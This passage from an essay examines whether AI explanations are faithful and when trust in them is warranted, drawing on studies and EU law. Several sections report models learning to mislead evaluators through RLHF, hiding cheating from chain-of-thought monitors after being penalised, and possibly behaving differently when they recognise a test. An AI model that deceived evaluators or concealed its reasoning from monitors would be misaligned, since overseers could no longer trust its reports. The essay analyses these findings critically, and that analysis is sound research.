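| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. People are probably even less likely to notice when an explanation leaves out whatever determined the decision, as many chains of thought did when a hint had changed the answer. The missing steps in this experiment left a gap in the argument, but an explanation that substitutes another reason may not leave one.

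Readers' trust in the system correlated with their agreement with its verdict, with a coefficient of 0.82. Park and colleagues suggest that people examine reasoning less when they like its conclusion. The same correlation would also appear if people who missed the error then found the verdict more acceptable, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. If half the readers of a neutral version reported an error, about 38 per cent would report one in the confident version. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, so a survey of people's trust would not have detected the harm.

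Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart what a model has learned. The charts helped some of them find gaps in the data, but the participants often misread the charts and became too confident about deploying the model, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. Some invented stories to explain the oddities. A later survey of about 200 professionals found similar confusion.

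False explanations can be more convincing than true ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) collected 23,840 observations from 1,192 people and found that explanations written to justify misinformation were more persuasive than honest ones. If a reader saw equal numbers of deceptive and honest explanations under those conditions, finding one persuasive would be a reason to think it was false.

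### Reading purposes into machines

The kind of reason an explanation gives can make it convincing. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to watch 14 short driving scenarios and explain what one of the cars did. Depending on the instructions, they explained how the car's actions served its goal, what had influenced it, or what would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the explanations.

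Raters preferred explanations that gave a purpose to those that described how things could have gone differently. The more purposeful an explanation seemed, the better and more trustworthy they judged it, and no other quality the researchers measured predicted these ratings as well. People were as likely to mention the mental states of a self-driving car as those of a human driver.

Dennett would have expected people to take the intentional stance towards a car in traffic, where it works well. But the writers were onlookers who knew nothing about the car's software, and the raters were judging the explanations, not deciding whether to get into the car. The raters also disfavoured a kind of explanation that is easy to test. For example, an engineer can use a simulator to check the claim that the car would not have stopped if no pedestrians had been crossing. In earlier research on a simple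 program that decided whether drivers had drunk too much, people found such explanations more satisfying than statements of the cause. Gyevnar and colleagues had predicted that this advantage might not carry over to machines complex enough to seem like agents.

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Páez doubts that researchers have shown that people really think robots have minds, or that thinking so makes people trust them. When researchers ask someone what a robot wants, the question may suggest that it wants something. Brain scans have given conflicting results. In one study, areas associated with understanding other people's intentions became more active as robots looked more human, while in another they did not respond to artificial agents at all. A 2011 review of research on trust found that a robot's performance affected trust the most. The driving study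 adds evidence about how people talk about machines, but its participants were also answering questions, one of which mentioned the car's goal.

Páez mainly argues about what designers should do if people trust machines that seem to have minds. Designers can encourage this trust by making a robot give the reasons a person would give. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl did so with a network that played the video game Frogger. They recorded people explaining their own moves, then trained a second network to turn the first one's moves into similar remarks, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". They did not intend these remarks to describe how the first network chose its moves. Páez writes that "in a sense, we have created lying robots" when robots offer such reasons without a disclaimer.

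He thinks features like these can make a machine's decisions harder to understand, because users get a satisfying story instead of an account of the process. Displays that show the process, such as a live diagram of a robot's software, make it harder to think of the robot as a person. He thinks how much opacity to tolerate depends on who is using the robot and what could go wrong. Someone who keeps a robot for company may not care how it chooses its words, but the clinic that supplied it has to know whether its advice could harm a vulnerable patient. We can normally believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt, but in law, finance and medicine he wants the stated reasons to match the process behind the decision.

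The two goals do not always conflict, and Páez does not claim that they are incompatible in principle. If a car's software changes lane because its planned route requires an exit, "it is moving over to take the exit" is both easy to understand and correct. The problem with the Frogger remarks is that they were not based on how the network chose its moves.

### Rewarding explanations for approval

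The Frogger researchers knew that their explanations were imitations, but misleading explanations can also arise when everyone involved wants true ones. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations of a decision, 20 of them true, and a program keeps the one that readers like best. If readers' approval has nothing to do with truth, the chosen explanation has a 20 per cent chance of being true. The chance may well be lower, because a false explanation can be whatever readers find most natural, while a true one has to fit what happened inside the model, which may be strange. Claude's description of carrying the 1, for example, is far more familiar than the parallel paths that Anthropic's researchers found.

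Training on human approval works much the same way, except that it changes the model instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this kind of training taught models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. This can happen without the model wanting to mislead anyone. Dennett gives the example of a cuckoo chick, which has a good reason to push the other eggs out of the nest but doesn't know it. Training can likewise reinforce a habit of sounding right because evaluators reward it.

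The researchers compared this with a perfect reward, which a model received only when its answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. Models trained with the perfect reward became more accurate, but evaluators' approval of them rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this training did not improve the explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing often said they were unsure. A company that chose between two models by their users' ratings could therefore pick the less accurate one. A perfect reward is available only where someone can check every answer, and even then it does not reward a model for explaining its answers truthfully.

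### Searching for a system and its story together

If explanations written afterwards are unreliable, developers could try searching for a system and its explanation together, keeping only pairs in which both score well. In a discussion of this idea with Flint, a reader of his essay on search and design proposed asking whether a thing works because of its explanation, as a designed thing does, or because it passed an evaluation. He argued that the explanation would still not be why a system found by joint search works, and that the result might be no safer.

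Flint at first resisted the distinction. He argued that an air conditioner does not work because of its instruction manual, which someone may have written after building the machine, but the manual still helps if it accurately describes how the machine works. He agreed, however, that joint search would fail, for the same reason he doubted searching for explanations alone. He thought the system and its explanation would have to be developed together, piece by piece.

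Flint's essay discusses an experiment that comes close to a joint search. Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis with an extra reward for behaving like a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that a doctor can read. On one task, the tree and the network agreed on about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. The reward depended on the network's outputs, so it could make the tree better at predicting the network's answers without making the network work like a tree internally.

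Joint search does work when a machine can check the explanation. Another reader gave the example of a sorting program with a formal proof. A search could generate pairs of programs and proofs and discard every pair that fails a proof checker. The remaining programs would sort correctly, and checking them would not require anyone to understand them, which answers part of Flint's objection. But a proof only establishes that a program meets a stated requirement, and nobody can yet state in formal terms what makes a reason for refusing a loan faithful. For such tasks, developers have to score explanations using people's judgement, predictions of behaviour or experiments on the mechanism, and the search will favour explanations that do well on whichever of these they use.

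### The assumption of good faith

Zerilli's assumption that machines have no hidden motives is safe for his parole network, because a separate method such as LIME produces the explanation. Any deception would have to come from the people who chose the method or reported its results.

Language models are different because they write their own explanations, and their developers now measure how often the models deceive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. In typical conversations, an automated monitor flagged about 2.1 per cent of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 4.8 per cent from an earlier model, o3.

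*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports on tests of whether models secretly withhold or distort information. The model o3 did so about 13 per cent of the time before special training and about 0.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers warn that some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. Because the tests were designed to provoke deception, neither figure indicates how often it happens in ordinary use.

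Zerilli's argument depends on the explanations being free of pressure to mislead, whatever its source. A defender of Zerilli could reply that these models have no motives, and that a false claim to have checked a calculation is only a habit that training rewarded. That may be true, and OpenAI's definition of deception doesn't settle it, but a reader given a false explanation because it earned approval in training is as badly informed as one given it by an official protecting a friend.

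### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

OpenAI's monitor for deception worked partly by reading the models' chains of thought, which can reveal things the final answers do not. Researchers call written reasoning monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect what the model is doing. Reasoning can be monitorable even if it is incomplete. Suppose a model mentions cheating in 60 per cent of the tasks on which it cheats and in 1 per cent of the others. By Bayes's rule, a mention multiplies the odds that it cheated by 60. The absence of a mention multiplies them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, which is mildly reassuring.

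*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a weaker model could catch much more cheating on programming tasks by reading a stronger model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions. The researchers then penalised the stronger model during training when its reasoning showed signs of cheating. It still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Training had again selected for approval, this time from an automated grader instead of a human reader. If the rate of mentions in the example fell from 60 to 5 per cent, the absence of a mention would reduce the odds of cheating by only 4 per cent, which is almost no reassurance.

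Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid putting such pressure directly on written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor, and discussed keeping that reasoning from automated graders. A grader without access to the reasoning cannot reward a model for making it look innocent. Some pressure may remain because the same network produces both the reasoning and the final answer, so training that changes one can change the other.

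A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor without the model deceiving anyone, either because the reasoning is shorter or because the network does more of the work without writing it down. In both cases, finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

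## When relying on an account is warranted

A developer can run thousands of tests to measure how often a model's written reasoning reveals cheating, but someone affected by a decision usually gets one explanation and no statistics. In *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, Baum, Köhl and Schmidt imagine a bank whose automated hiring system ranks a young black woman last among the applicants. If the bank's letter gave lack of relevant work experience as the reason, she could spend a few years gaining experience and apply again, or she could complain of discrimination. Which of these makes sense depends on whether the reason is true.

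### Trusting a system and trusting an account

Trusting the hiring system means expecting it to rank applicants well, while trusting the account in the letter means expecting it to be right about why she came last. Evidence for one may not support the other. The ranking could predict job performance very well even if the explanation came from a separate program that had no access to how the ranking worked. An accurate account can also reveal a bad system. If the bank truthfully told her that the system marks down black applicants, she would have some reason to believe the explanations and a strong reason to reject the rankings.

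Sometimes an accurate account makes a poor system usable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin toss. Suppose it assesses borrowers and is right about 90 per cent of employees and 10 per cent of self-employed people, and that the two groups are equally large. A loan officer who learns this can anticipate when the model will be right, even though its accuracy has not changed. She can rely on it for employees and ignore, or even reverse, its answers for the self-employed.

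Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define trust as a belief that someone or something will act in one's interest, together with a willingness to be vulnerable if it does not. A person who sees no risk therefore has no need to trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Evidence normally connects a person's trust to the quality of what they trust. If a recruiter trusts a ranking system because its supplier has an impressive office, his trust is unwarranted even if the system is good, because he would have trusted a bad one just as much. If good test results persuaded him, bad ones would probably have put him off.

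Too little trust can be as harmful as too much. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites an accident of each kind. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia departed from the computer's route, and the ship hit a reef. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed, and the plane crashed.

### A tested track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood, but they had evidence that both drugs worked. Convincing explanations, by contrast, have misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

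Some writers on medical ethics conclude that hospitals should judge an opaque diagnostic program by testing it, as they would a drug. If the opaque program detects 92 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable one detects 85, a hospital that insists on the interpretable one will miss seven more. According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, several authors have suggested that prioritising interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". That article replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them, since a program can help detect cancers only if doctors use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can help clinicians work more accurately with a program, although the experiments on reliance gave mixed results. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, doubt that hospitals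 have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. They argue that once developers have specified where and for what purpose they will use a model, they can find one that is either both accurate and interpretable or clearly preferable as a source of knowledge.

A test justifies relying on a system only for the use tested. The pneumonia system that classed asthma patients as low-risk may have correctly predicted how they would fare under the hospital's usual care. That accuracy would be a good reason to use the system to predict outcomes under the same care, but not to decide which patients could safely go without that care.

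Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop a general version of the track-record view for computer simulations. A simulation takes far too many steps for a scientist to check them all, so Durán and Formanek draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make one good cup by luck, but if a good cup comes from a reliable machine, the next is likely to be good too.

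On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists check whether models with different structures agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other larger populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how much of the population it would affect.
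- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before bring some support with them, at least in the same field.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is usually weak evidence by itself, but climate scientists depend on it more because they have little data for validation.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the approach to machine learning. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing defeasible reasons, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.

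These sources have to be reliable too. A simulation that depends on random numbers is untrustworthy if the program that generates those numbers is faulty. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to prove that a process is reliable before relying on it, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to be able to defend their methods. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of justification ends. In practice, it can often end with an observation that doesn't depend on another opaque process, such as whether the epidemic peaked in the predicted week.

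On this view, the applicant should ask how the bank has tested its rankings and, separately, its explanations. The rankings are hard to test because the bank sees how well people perform only if it hires them. Suppose it hires the top 50 of 1,000 applicants and 45 of them do well. The bank still doesn't know whether the people at the bottom would have done badly. To find out, it would have to hire some low-ranked applicants or learn how they did elsewhere. Robustness analysis would not solve this problem if the bank compared two systems trained on the same biased hiring records, since both could produce the same wrong rankings.

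The explanations are easier to test. The bank could take 500 applications that it rejected for lack of experience, add three years of relevant work to each, and report how many would have risen substantially in the ranking.

### Running the system at will

Shen argues that people can judge a model by running it, without understanding how it works. The argument distinguishes four levels of access:

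| Level | What the person can do | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing, because she does not know the model exists | nothing |
| 1 | run the model to a limited extent, if at all | what kinds of input and output it has |
| 2 | run it whenever she likes, on any data | how well it performs on any task |
| 3 | also understand its internal workings | what it has learned and how it decides |

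In simplified notation, Shen measures how far a person should trust a model with a particular job as

P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

where f is the model, T is the set of tasks it has to do and D is the kind of data it will meet. S equals 1 if the model performs well enough and 0 if it does not, and B is the evidence about its behaviour. The formula gives the probability of success in light of that evidence. Since someone at level 2 can run the model on any task and data, Shen concludes that this level is sufficient and that interpretability is unnecessary.

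That conclusion holds only if she has the data that matter and can recognise success. Shen acknowledges that she often lacks such data and has to infer from substitutes. Knowing how the model works can then reveal a fault that would otherwise take many tests to find. For example, one network had learned to identify chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon. Anyone who knew this could predict, without collecting any test pictures, that the network would fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon.

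Shen also claims that level 2 access is necessary, because reading a complex program is no substitute for running it. This is good advice for most software, but too strong as a general rule. As Shen grants, knowledge of the internals can be enough when the model and its task are simple. For example, a short proof can show that a sorting program works.

Track records are least useful when conditions change. Developers of some early medical models tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Grote and Buchholz explain that learning from examples carries no guarantee unless the examples are numerous enough and represent the setting where people will use the model. If the bank tested its system on applicants for cashier jobs and now uses it to choose business loan advisers, every published test result may be correct but not apply to her.

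The applicant is at level 1 at best, since she sent in one application and received one ranking. According to Shen's argument, she should ask to rerun her application with different entries, or ask for results from an independent tester who can do so. The bank has some reason to prefer a tester, because applicants with unlimited access could learn to write applications that exploit the system's weaknesses.

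### Explicit commitments

Tests are useful only if someone has specified what the system should do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to do something specific in a specific context. They call this a contract and insist that it be explicit. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, and they use the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a list of examples. They favour the word "contract" because it implies that the developer has an obligation. People can have warranted trust in a contract because they have observed the system's reasoning or its behaviour.

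The applicant should therefore ask what the bank has promised. It may have promised that the system ignores race, and that any reason given to an applicant made a real difference to her rank. The bank could make this second promise, about accounts, precise by stating how much a change in the cited factor must alter the ranking. Reading the promises would not be enough, because people can believe that a system will behave as promised for reasons unrelated to whether it will. She could tell whether it does if someone independent of the bank had tested both promises on applications like hers and published the results.

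The main weakness of commitments is that they cover only what the people making them foresaw. A bank that promises to ignore race may not have considered that the names of schools and clubs can carry much of the same information. It could promise to ignore these too, but the system might then rely on something else.

A general promise to be fair avoids the list but is ambiguous. Suppose 100 white and 100 black applicants apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the white and 30 of the black applicants have. A system that accepts exactly the applicants who have the certificate treats equally qualified people alike, but it accepts white applicants at a higher rate. The bank has kept its promise under one definition of fairness and broken it under another. Shen notes that there are dozens of definitions, some contradictory, and that a person may recognise unfairness before she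 can say which definition the system violates.

People may also care about things that no test of the system covers. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited at a job agency and a block of flats for mostly retired residents. Each person could ask questions before deciding whether to adopt either a program that predicts employment or a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Those who saw the system as risky asked about the intentions behind its use, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Similarly, the applicant may want to know whether the bank bought its system to find better staff or to avoid reading applications. She cannot learn this from the system's behaviour, so she needs an answer from the bank.

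### The reasons on which the system acted

Baum and colleagues think that keeping commitments is not enough. They borrow Immanuel Kant's example of a merchant who never cheats his customers because he worries about his reputation. Customers can rely on him to be honest, but he is not trustworthy, because he acts out of self-interest. In their view, a system is fully trustworthy if and only if it meets four conditions:

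1. It generally does its job competently.
2. It does so for permissible reasons.
3. It can explain its actions by citing the reasons for which it acted.
4. Its explanations are accurate.

A system's reasons, in this sense, are its goals and the information it uses to pursue them. The bank's system might have the goal of sorting applicants by qualification and use their previous jobs as information. A complete record of the network's signals would not help the applicant, just as Zerilli's full list of parameters would not help a prisoner. The explanation must also use concepts that she can understand. If the system has discovered a quality of perfect employees that no human has a concept for, which Baum and colleagues call "blagh", telling her that the top candidate has it would be accurate but useless.

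To apply these conditions, she would ask which considerations actually put her last. "You lacked the required experience" would count as an answer if it were true of her and the system had used it. An admission that the system treats black applicants as less qualified would meet the fourth condition but not the second. Baum and colleagues think that such an honest admission damages the system's trustworthiness less than a false excuse does. This is plausible if we mean the trustworthiness of its explanations. The admission would also help her challenge the decision, but it gives her no reason to accept the ranking.

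Her difficulty is that reasons that played no part in a decision can fit it perfectly. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts integers. If every test list is in descending order, such as [5, 3, 0], nobody can tell from the results whether the program sorts each list or just reverses it. Testing it on [3, 5, 0] would settle this, because sorting gives [0, 3, 5] and reversing gives [0, 5, 3]. Such a test is harder to design for a hiring system, because nobody can specify exactly what the right ranking is. Several explanations may fit all the system's rankings, and only some of those explanations may be permissible.

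Baum and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts. A "confabulator" invents explanations that people can understand, and an "extractor" records what really happened inside the system. A "matchmaker" then picks an invented explanation that accounts for the same outputs as the real one and is permissible only if the real one is. But making that choice requires determining whether the real reasons were permissible, which is what the applicant wants to find out. Baum and colleagues themselves ask how anyone could be certain that these parts are trustworthy.

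An auditor can do some of the matchmaker's work by experiment. Suppose the applicant came last of 100, and the auditor reruns her application with changes:

| Change to her application | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Three more years of relevant experience | 96 |
| Different name and other signs of race | 45 |
| Both | 20 |

On these figures, the bank's letter is partly true, since more experience would have helped her a little. But it omits the factor that made the larger difference, and if she believed it, she might spend three years gaining four places. The auditor would need to repeat the experiment on many applications, because hers could be unusual. Even then, the results could understate the effect of race if other signs of it remained in the files.

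### Whether a machine's word counts as testimony

If the hiring system is a language model, it can write the explanation itself, and the applicant has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers call learning from what others say testimony, and they disagree about whether a hearer needs independent support for believing a speaker. According to a view associated with David Hume, the hearer needs evidence from experience that speakers of this kind are usually right about such things. Thomas Reid held that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has a reason for doubt.

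On Hume's view, the model's explanation is worth only as much as its record of correct explanations, so calling it testimony adds nothing to the track-record view. Reid's view seems to allow more trust, but it relies on a natural honesty that nobody has shown language models to have. Experiments also give reasons for doubt. For example, when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, it acknowledged them only a quarter of the time. On either view, the applicant therefore needs independent support, at least until someone has tested the model's explanations of its rankings.

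*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) rejects such explanations altogether. When a user asks for one, the program just runs the model again, and the result is an output like any other. This is a good reason not to assume that an explanation is grounded, but the later experiments by Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some are.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects to dismissing a whole category of machine reports. When a model gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, people treat the statement as testimony and check it if they can. When it reports an inner state, they often dismiss the report without considering that system's track record. But establishing a track record requires some way to check the reports, and the date of a battle is much easier to check than whether a model finds a question interesting. The explanation of a ranking falls between these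 cases. It concerns a process inside the system, but it also implies that certain changes to the application would alter the result, which an auditor can test.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a model's statements about its own "mind" as evidence. Roughly, the words have to refer to the state they seem to describe (reference), and that state has to help cause them (causation). She used 40 test items to follow how such statements changed during training. Statements the model made before it was trained as an assistant failed the first condition. Later ones still varied with the framing of the question and showed no dependence on the model's state. Her results are about claims such as being conscious, so they don't show that explanations of rankings fail too, but the same conditions can apply to those explanations. If the model cites "relevant experience",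 the phrase has to refer to something the system used, and that use has to have affected what the model wrote.

The applicant could also treat the bank as the speaker, since it sent the letter and is responsible for the contents. That gives her better grounds for believing the explanation if the bank checked it first. If the bank merely forwarded the model's text, she can complain to the bank but has no further evidence that the reason is true.

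### What European law accepts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an adequate explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. An explanation consistent with that score could not have explained why the operator refused her.

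The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is therefore enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining the decision.

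The court suggested that, for assessments like CK's, telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This resembles Zerilli's standard, since a company can do it without describing the mechanism. But the company must explain what it actually did, so a convincing story unconnected to the decision would not be enough.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked whether the explanation was true. The CJEU did not require the company to give her all of this. If a company claims that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which can examine all of it before deciding how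 much the person may see.

Whether the job applicant has the same right depends on how the bank uses its ranking. The GDPR's rules cover decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and its preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier case involving the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU interpreted these rules broadly. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. By the same reasoning, the bank probably could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve the ranking without looking at it. It would have a better argument if recruiters read every application and often disagreed with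 the ranking.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right, which applies even if the decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and those for recruitment systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so the applicant may not be able to rely on it before the later date.

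If recruiters read only the top 50 applications, the applicant could learn from an explanation of the system's role that nobody at the bank considered hers. She would not learn this from the reasons for her rank.
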